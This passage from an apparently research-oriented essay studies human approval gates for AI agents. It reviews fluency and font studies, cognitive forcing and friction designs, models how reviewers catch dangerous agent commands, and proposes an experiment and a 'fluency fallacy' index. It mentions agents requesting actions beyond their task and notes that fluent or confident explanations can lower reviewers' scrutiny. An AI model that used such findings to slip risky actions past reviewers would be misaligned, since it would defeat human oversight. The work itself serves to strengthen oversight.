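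A study this small can also mislead when there is a real effect. With 20 people per group, a difference must be at least 0.64 standard deviations to reach the usual threshold of significance. If the true effect is 0.1 standard deviations, any significant result will either exaggerate it more than sixfold or get its direction wrong.

Alter and colleagues also reported that, in a study of 41 people, a hard-to-read font raised correct answers on logic puzzles from 42% to 64%. Those percentages cover only two of the six puzzles, because the researchers excluded the others as too easy or too hard. Many Labs 2 (2018), a large international replication project, repeated the experiment with 6,935 people. They solved an average of 1.03 puzzles with the hard-to-read font and 1.06 with the easy one.

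In the studies that measured time, hard-to-read fonts slowed people down slightly, from 50 seconds to 53 on the three puzzles. People may have spent the extra seconds making out the letters. So if a company changed the font and its reviewers spent 6% longer on each request, that wouldn't show they were checking more.

### Hard-to-read fonts and memory

Diemand-Yauman, Oppenheimer and Vaughan (2011) reported that students learned more from material in hard-to-read fonts. Rummer, Schweppe and Schwede (2015), in *Fortune is fickle*, pointed out that the hard fonts in those experiments were also unusual, which may have drawn attention to the material. They found no effect on learning in their own experiments. Also in 2015, Meyer and colleagues still thought the evidence favoured a benefit for memory, though not for reasoning. A meta-analysis by Xie and colleagues (2018) found no overall effect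 on learning.

Sans Forgetica, a typeface with slanted letters and gaps in the strokes, was designed to apply the theory and help people remember what they read. *Disfluent Difficulties Are Not Desirable Difficulties* reports that it had no effect on memory. Even if an odd font helped by standing out, it would stop standing out if an approval gate used it for every request.

### Noticing a false premise

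Reviewing is more like noticing an error in a plausible text than like solving a puzzle. Psychologists study this with the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Most people answer "two" even though they know the ark was Noah's, a mistake called the Moses illusion.

Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, gave 32 students this question in either a clear font or a harder-to-read grey script. They first told the students that some questions might be faulty, gave an example, and asked them to answer "can't say" to those. Each student also got a sound question, about which country is famous for cuckoo clocks, chocolate, banks and pocket knives. A second experiment with 60 students used a different false question, about what swallowed Joshua (it was Jonah who was swallowed).

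In *Replication of Fluency and the detection of misleading questions* (2024), Allen, Kwon and colleagues repeated the Moses experiment online with 52 people. Boskovic's *Replication of Study 1 by Song & Schwartz* (2024), a separate write-up of the same data, reports how participants answered the question that contained no error. Meyer and colleagues had earlier asked the Moses question to 539 people waiting for fireworks in Boston, without warning them about faulty questions.

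| Experiment | Font | Fell for the false question | Answered the sound question correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and Schwarz, Moses | Easy | 15 of 17 (88%) | 15 of 17 (88%) |
| | Hard | 8 of 15 (53%) | 8 of 15 (53%) |
| Song and Schwarz, Joshua | Easy | 14 of 30 (47%) | 19 of 30 (63%) |
| | Hard | 7 of 30 (23%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |
| Allen and colleagues, Moses | Easy | 23 of 25 (92%) | 13 of 26 (50%) |
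| | Hard | 18 of 26 (69%) | 15 of 26 (58%) |
| Meyer and colleagues, Moses, no warning | Easy | 69% | Not asked |
| | Hard | 66% | Not asked |

In the first experiment, the hard-to-read font made people less likely to give the obvious answer, whether it was wrong or right. If withholding that answer counts as a refusal, people refused 12% of the time on both questions with the easy font and 47% of the time on both with the hard one. Sensitivity (d′) was zero with both fonts, and only the criterion (c) changed. If the same rates applied to 1,000 requests, 50 of them dangerous, reviewers reading the hard font would catch about 17 more dangerous requests and refuse about 330 more safe ones.

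The hard font does better on a stricter count that includes only "can't say" answers. These rose from 1 of 17 to 6 of 15 on the Moses question, and nobody gave that answer to the sound question. The students with the hard font who missed the sound question named another country or said they didn't know. Reviewers with that kind of doubt might well refuse an action if an approval gate only lets them approve or refuse. A third button would let them ask the agent a question instead.

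In the replication, people with the hard font fell for the false question less often and did no worse on the sound one. Boskovic suggests that the worse performance on the sound question in the original may have been a chance result in a small sample. The improvement on the false question could also be due to chance, since the three experiments that found it had 144 participants in total, about a quarter of the number who answered at the fireworks. The fireworks test is precise enough to rule out a drop of 20 points in its own setting.

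The warning may explain the difference. Perhaps a hard-to-read font helps only people who already expect faulty questions. A reviewer knows that an agent can be wrong, but after a long run of harmless requests, the reviewer may be more like the fireworks crowd.

This remedy has further problems at an approval gate. Song and Schwarz expect the effect to disappear once readers notice that the font is causing the difficulty, and a reviewer who sees the same font all day would almost certainly notice. Their participants could also catch the mistake by reading carefully because they already knew about Noah, whereas a reviewer who hasn't seen the server can't check "newer copies exist" that way. Putting the command in the hard font too would only make the folder called `latest` easier to miss.

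### Deciding first, waiting or asking

Cognitive forcing is a more direct way to make people think. It adds a step meant to interrupt quick, intuitive decisions. Doctors have used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" this way. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*.

Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals. For each one they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrates. A simulated AI system recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had one of three forcing designs:

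- decide alone first, then see the advice and revise the decision if they wished
- wait 30 seconds for the advice to appear
- click a button to see the advice

The table gives the results for picking the ingredient to remove, averaged over the three forcing designs, which did not differ significantly from one another.

| Result | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
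| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points, but when the advice was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no advice. On the full task, which also required choosing the best replacement, the drop in overreliance was small (30% to 26%) and could have been due to chance.

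Overall accuracy hardly changed, so people must have done worse on the questions the AI got right. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the averages imply that people followed correct advice about 72% of the time when they saw it immediately and 67% of the time with forcing. If rejecting the advice counts as a refusal, d′ rises from roughly 0.2 to 0.5 and c falls from roughly 0.5 to 0.2. These rough figures suggest that people became somewhat better at telling good advice from bad and also readier to reject advice overall. There is no comparable evidence that hard-to-read fonts improve this ability to tell good advice from bad.

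Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, but on average the forcing designs were only slightly less popular. People rated their wish to use the system often at 3.62 out of 5 with forcing and 3.78 without it, a difference that could be chance, though they found the forcing designs significantly more complex. There was a clearer correlation between liking and trusting a design more and doing worse when the AI was wrong. As with the two-sided format in Palod and colleagues' study, the safer design may not be the one users prefer. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a review of more than 100 studies in which people preferred to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks.

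The benefit also depended on the user. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy effortful thinking went from 2% to 11% correct on the full task, while others went from 3% to 6%, a change that could be due to chance. On the easier part, picking the ingredient to remove, both groups improved by about 20 points. So forcing may get almost anyone to reconsider the AI's suggestion, but reconsidering it is not enough to find the best answer.

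At an approval gate, deciding first would mean that the reviewer sees the command and makes a provisional decision before seeing the agent's explanation. This suits an administrator who can read `rm -r`, but a colleague in sales would be guessing and might then rely on the explanation even more. Putting the explanation behind a button resembles the third design, but Buçinca and colleagues hid the advice as well as its explanation, whereas an approval gate has to show the action the agent proposes.

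### Friction in AI tools and agents

More recent designs ask people to work with the content of the AI's output. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this on plans, which are closer to an agent's requests than pictures of meals are, in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They had 214 people use AI for writing tasks and gave them a plan along with a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, another considered how the result would change if a key step were different, and a third did both.

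The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most and did not increase mental load. Adding the what-if questions to them did not seem to help further and may have been harmful, yet people rated the what-if questions as more helpful. In the backup example, a question about assumptions would direct the reviewer to "newer copies exist". The reduction in overreliance could still reflect a change in criterion (c) rather than in sensitivity (d′).

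*Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) lists other designs. One makes people hold down the send button for longer if their prompt is short. Another shows AI-written code but won't let people use it until they have answered questions about highlighted parts. The first adds effort unrelated to whether an output is correct, so at a gate it would mostly make approval more annoying. The second could improve sensitivity, because people have to read the code to answer the questions.

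Some websites make people type the name of a project before deleting it. No published trial seems to have tested typed confirmation for agents' requests, but whether it helps probably depends on what the reviewer has to type. Having to type `latest` would force reviewers to read the name of the folder they are about to lose, unless they copied and pasted it, whereas typing "yes" only takes time.

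There is some evidence that delays help. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) cites work in which well-framed delays helped people distinguish correct from incorrect advice, which would be a gain in sensitivity. It also describes a study of highlighted text in which people skimmed when there was too little friction, but too much became a burden. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites studies in which forcing people to work harder worsened automation bias or contributed to alert fatigue among doctors.

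Extra thought before the agent starts may not help reviewers when they later decide whether to approve its actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. One group approved each action individually. Another group first set a rule (allow, ask or never) for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something.

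The people with rules blocked about 40% of the excessive actions, compared with about 60% for those who approved each action. The people with rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. They then approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, and "allow" rules let through the other 15. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but people who saw fewer prompts did not review them more strictly. This is a small piece of evidence against the view that the number of prompts is the main problem, although the two designs differed in other ways.

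More effort also doesn't guarantee better decisions. In a test by Hossain and colleagues, people spent longer on the full log than on the consequence screen but didn't catch more unsafe requests.

### When the extra effort is worth it

A forced step takes time on every request, while its benefit comes only from the dangerous ones. Suppose the step takes k seconds, raises the catch rate by ΔH and raises the false refusal rate by ΔF. If a share p of requests is dangerous, approving one of these costs L seconds to repair, and refusing a safe request costs m seconds, then the step is worth having when:

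p × ΔH × L > k + (1 − p) × ΔF × m

The table shows how large the loss L must be if the step works as well as cognitive forcing did in the meal experiment (ΔH = 16 points, ΔF = 5 points) and a needless refusal wastes one minute.

| Dangerous requests (p) | 30-second step | 5-second step |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.1 hours | 16 minutes |
| 1% | 5.7 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 0.1% | 57 hours | 14 hours |

For someone who answers 100 prompts a day, a 30-second wait on each adds 50 minutes. The wait would be absurd for edits that take a moment to undo, but reasonable for an action that could destroy a production database. A hard-to-read font would take much less time, but it isn't justified even for high-stakes actions if it doesn't help reviewers catch more bad ones.

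These thresholds are probably too low for a working gate. Participants in the meal experiment answered only 12 scored questions with each design, while a developer might go through the same forced step that many times in an hour and learn to click past it. Developers should be less likely to click past a question about the particular action than a fixed delay, but someone or something has to write that question, and if the agent does, it also chooses where the reviewer looks.

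Checks in the middle of a task can also save time. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 48 people worked with an agent on long tasks. Confirming steps along the way cut completion time by 13.5% compared with confirming only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. It probably saved time because people caught mistakes before the agent built on them. The saving depends on where the checks come, and a prompt for every command would soon cancel it out.

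The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* cared about whether an action could be undone and wanted important actions to be easier to review without constant interruptions. Reserving forced steps for irreversible actions would fit both preferences and keep the steps rare enough to be noticed. But the software would have to recognise which actions are irreversible, and a command such as `python3 setup.py` contains very little information about whether its effects can be undone.

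## How large the effect could be and how to measure it

No experiment has varied readability alone at an approval gate, but a simple model can show which gates have the most to lose. It is an illustration, not an estimate:

catch rate = v × s + (1 − v) × u

Here v is the chance that the reviewer checks the action, s is the chance that they refuse a dangerous action after checking it, and u is the chance that they refuse a dangerous action without checking it.

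### An inattentive gate and an attentive one

Suppose s = 0.9 and u = 0.02. The low u fits Anthropic's finding that users reject only 3% of permission prompts, since careless refusals can hardly be much more common than refusals overall. The professional testers in Anthropic's study caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, which implies v ≈ 0.13. If fluent explanations cut checking by a quarter, v falls to about 0.10 and the catch rate falls to 10.7%.

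At an attentive gate, where v = 0.8, the same cut lowers v to 0.6 and the catch rate from about 72% to 55%. The number of dangerous actions that get through rises by 64%, compared with 3% at the inattentive gate. Under this model, fluency does the most damage where people still read, because it can't reduce checking much when a reviewer rarely checks.

The cut of a quarter is an assumption. The nearest evidence is from Warren and colleagues' fact-checking study, in which the share of people who opened all the evidence was about a third lower when they had an explanation. Making an existing explanation more fluent would probably have a smaller effect than providing one where there was none.

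Attentive reviewers might also be harder to distract. However, a cut of only 4% in their checking would lower it by as many percentage points as a 25% cut would at the inattentive gate. The total harm also depends on where the dangerous requests go. If the inattentive gate received six times as many as the attentive gate, a 25% cut in checking at both would let about the same number of extra dangerous actions through each.

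The results depend on s and u in different ways. In the table, the inattentive gate always starts with a catch rate of 13.6%, so v has to change to match that rate, while the attentive gate always starts with v = 0.8.

| s | u | v at the inattentive gate | Inattentive gate after the cut | Attentive gate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 13% | 10.7% | 72% → 55% |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 24% | 10.7% | 40% → 31% |
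| 0.2 | 0.02 | 64% | 10.7% | 16% → 13% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 15% | 10.2% | 72% → 54% |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 4.5% | 12.7% | 74% → 58% |

At the inattentive gate, the loss is always a quarter of the gap between the catch rate and u, whatever the value of s. But s does change why the catch rate is poor. If s = 0.9, the testers hardly ever checked, whereas if s = 0.2, they checked most of the time but seldom recognised the danger. The attentive gate loses only three or four points when s = 0.2, so its loss can be large only if its reviewers understand what they read.

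If u were high, fluency would hardly matter at the inattentive gate, but the testers' behaviour late in a session suggests that u was low. After 50 or more prompts, they refused only about 5% of dangerous commands, so u was at most about 5% unless it changed during the session.

The same figures allow a rough comparison between fluency and fatigue. With s = 0.9 and u = 0.02, the drop in the catch rate from 17% early in a session to 5% late in it means checking fell by about four fifths. If fluency cut checking by a quarter, the catch rate would fall from 17% to about 13% early in the session and from 5% to about 4% late in it. If fatigue caused the drop from 17% to 5%, it did far more harm than fluency would at either point.

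Fluency could also change s or u. If belief in the explanation lowered s from 0.9 to 0.8, the catch rate would fall by 8 points at the attentive gate and by 1.3 at the inattentive one. Greater belief could remove the few unchecked refusals, but this would lower the catch rate by less than 2 points at either gate because u is already low.

The catch rate alone is a poor guide to how often people check. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, the 34 people who approved each action separately refused 142 of 238 actions that went beyond the task. With s = 0.9 and u = 0.02, that implies v ≈ 0.66. But 27 of the 34 refused to let the agent post publicly that they were travelling, while four refused an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. The other 30 may well have read the request and not minded the call, so an experiment has to record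 checking directly.

### An experiment to separate the three views

Participants could supervise an agent that looks after a server and answer 50 requests, one of them dangerous. The dangerous request would be the deletion whose command names the folder `latest`. The experiment would hold the action and the facts fixed and vary three features independently:

- the explanation is easy or hard to read
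- the agent writes "I think newer copies exist" or "I am certain newer copies exist"
- the command appears beside the explanation or does not appear

In every version, a button would open the folders' contents and the agent's log, and the software would record who clicked it and how long they looked. The dangerous request would be randomly placed early or late in the session. The false refusal rate would be the share of the 49 safe requests that people refused.

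Each participant should see only one style of writing. People seem to judge ease by comparison, so a session that mixed smooth and clumsy explanations could produce a larger effect than reviewers of a single agent would experience. An extra group that saw both styles would show whether mixing them changes the result. Before the experiment, other people should rate how certain and competent the agent seems in each explanation, because clumsy prose might lower either impression.

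The three views make different predictions.

| Comparison | Fluency weakens the gate | Habit and volume matter more | Clear explanations help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy text against hard text | Fewer people open the evidence, and the catch rate falls | Hardly any difference | The catch rate rises without more false refusals, provided the command is visible |
| "I am certain" against "I think" | Fewer people open the evidence, and the catch rate falls | Hardly any difference | No benefit, because certainty makes nothing easier to check |
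| Command shown against not shown | The harm from easy text shrinks but does not disappear | Little benefit, because few people read the command | A large benefit, especially with easy text |
| Late in the session against early | No firm prediction | Checking and the catch rate fall sharply | No firm prediction |

If easy text lowered the catch rate early in the session but not late, that would support the checking model, in which fluency matters only while people are still reading. If it lowered the catch rate late but not early, that would support the idea that tired reviewers rely on how a text sounds.

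Clicks are an imperfect measure of checking. Someone can compare the explanation with a visible command without opening anything, and people who choose to click may be better at spotting danger than those who don't. For a random part of the sample, the evidence could therefore open automatically with the dangerous request. The catch rate in that group would give a fairer estimate of s.

Existing studies supply parts of this design. Hossain and colleagues kept the facts the same and changed how they were organised, but half of their requests were unsafe, and they ask for studies that vary this share. In the study of permission policies, all participants saw the same plain description of each action, with technical tool names behind a "more info" icon. Its author proposes experiments that vary the wording and timing of requests.

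### How many people it would take

With one dangerous request per person, each participant provides a single caught-or-missed result. The number of people needed per group, for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference with the usual two-sided 5% test, is approximately:

n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates and m is their average.

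| Catch rates to tell apart | People per group |
|---|---|
| 72.4% and 54.8% (the attentive gate) | about 115 |
| 50% and 40% | about 390 |
| 13.6% and 10.7% (the inattentive gate) | about 2,000 |

An effect of fluency is therefore hardest to detect at an approval gate where reviewers pay little attention. Even if Anthropic had split its 1,053 testers between two styles of explanation, it could have reliably detected only a fall at least as large as one from 13.6% to about 8%. In the checking model, fluency would have to cut checking by nearly half to cause a fall that large.

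These numbers are for comparing two groups. All participants can count toward every comparison in the experiment, so about 780 people in total would be enough to test readability, wording and the visible command separately if each changed the catch rate from 50% to 40%. Testing whether the effect of readability differs between early and late requests would take about four times as many people for a difference of the same size.

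Showing each person several dangerous requests would reduce the number of people needed, but less than proportionally, because one person's decisions resemble each other. With four dangerous requests each and a correlation of 0.3 between a person's decisions, the study would need a little under half as many people. Dangerous requests would also be less rare, and people who noticed the first one would probably look harder for the next.

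A result that isn't statistically significant would not by itself support the view that habit matters more. Riesthuis, Otgaar and Bücken (2025), in *Ready to ROC?*, recommend deciding beforehand on the smallest effect that would matter, then testing whether the true effect is smaller than that. If readability made no difference at a gate with a catch rate near 50%, showing that the effect was under 10 percentage points would take about 430 people per group, and showing that it was under 5 would take about 1,700.

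A company with many users could reach such numbers in ordinary work by planting known errors, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest, and changing only the text of the request, as in Anthropic's study.

### Measuring the "fluency fallacy"

Approvals show what people decide, but a rating can show how convincing they found the request. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating LLM in Agent-Based Social Simulation*, propose a measure based on such ratings. They are concerned with researchers who use language models to simulate people and then judge whether the simulated decisions make sense. They define the fluency fallacy as evaluators' systematic inability to tell valid decisions from invalid ones behind fluent justifications. Their index is:

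FF = 1 − AUC

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen valid decision gets a higher plausibility rating than a randomly chosen invalid one, with ties counting as half. FF is therefore 0 when every valid decision is rated higher than every invalid one, and 0.5 when the ratings separate the two no better than chance. Above 0.5, people tend to rate the invalid decisions as more plausible than the valid ones.

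For an approval gate, "valid" could mean that the action is safe. Reviewers could use the five-point scale from *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), which runs from "impossible" to "very likely". The paper uses it to collect ratings with and without a machine-written rationale. In this invented example, a reviewer rates four safe and four dangerous requests and approves anything rated 3 or higher.

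| Explanations | Ratings of safe requests | Ratings of dangerous requests | FF | Dangerous requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy | 4, 3, 3, 2 | 3, 2, 1, 1 | 0.16 | 1 of 4 |
| Smooth, every rating one point higher | 5, 4, 4, 3 | 4, 3, 2, 2 | 0.16 | 2 of 4 |
| Smooth, both kinds rated alike | 5, 4, 4, 3 | 5, 4, 4, 3 | 0.50 | 4 of 4 |
| Smooth, dangerous requests rated higher | 4, 3, 3, 2 | 5, 4, 4, 3 | 0.81 | 4 of 4 |

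There are 16 ways to pair a safe request with a dangerous one. With the clumsy explanations, the safe request has the higher rating in 12 pairs and ties in three, so AUC = 13.5/16 ≈ 0.84.

If smoother writing raises every rating by one point, the reviewer approves another dangerous request but FF stays the same. Taillandier and colleagues chose FF partly for this reason. The average plausibility of invalid decisions can't distinguish a lenient evaluator from one who can't tell valid decisions from invalid ones. But a company that tracked only FF would miss the additional dangerous request being approved, so it would also need to track the catch rate and the false refusal rate.

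FF and d′ both measure sensitivity. The difference is that d′ comes from a single threshold, such as the reviewer's choice to approve or refuse, while AUC covers every threshold on the rating scale. If suspicion follows normal distributions with the same spread for safe and dangerous requests, one can be converted into the other:

AUC = Φ(d′ / √2)

Φ converts a position on the standard normal curve into a proportion, so it reverses z. The reviewer in the earlier example had d′ = 1.53, which gives FF ≈ 0.14. FF stayed at about 0.14 when both the catch rate and the false refusal rate fell, but it rose to about 0.23 when only the catch rate fell, because d′ dropped to 1.03.

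Ratings have some advantages over approvals. AUC stays finite when a reviewer catches every dangerous request, whereas d′ does not. Ratings also let researchers estimate whether the two distributions have different spreads, which cannot be estimated from a single pair of catch and false refusal rates (Selker, van den Bergh and colleagues, 2019, *Parsimonious estimation of signal detection models from confidence ratings*). Researchers can still get d′ from ratings by choosing a cut-off, as in *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms*, where ratings above 50 counted as "abnormal".

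The rating scale can also distort the result. If smooth writing pushes most ratings up to 5, safe and dangerous requests will more often get the same rating, and greater leniency will look like a loss of sensitivity. Asking for a rating before the decision could also protect reviewers from the influence of smooth writing, as early truth judgments protect people from the effect of repetition. The ratings should therefore come after the decision or from a separate group.

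The index does not show that fluency caused the failure, because FF would also be 0.5 if the screen lacked the necessary facts or the reviewer couldn't read shell commands. To isolate fluency, researchers would have to compare FF for easy and hard explanations of the same actions. Taillandier and colleagues propose the index but report no data. They also recommend judging simulated decisions from logs alone, without the written justifications. At an approval gate, researchers could compare reviewers who see only the action record with reviewers who also see the agent's explanation, to learn which group judges better.
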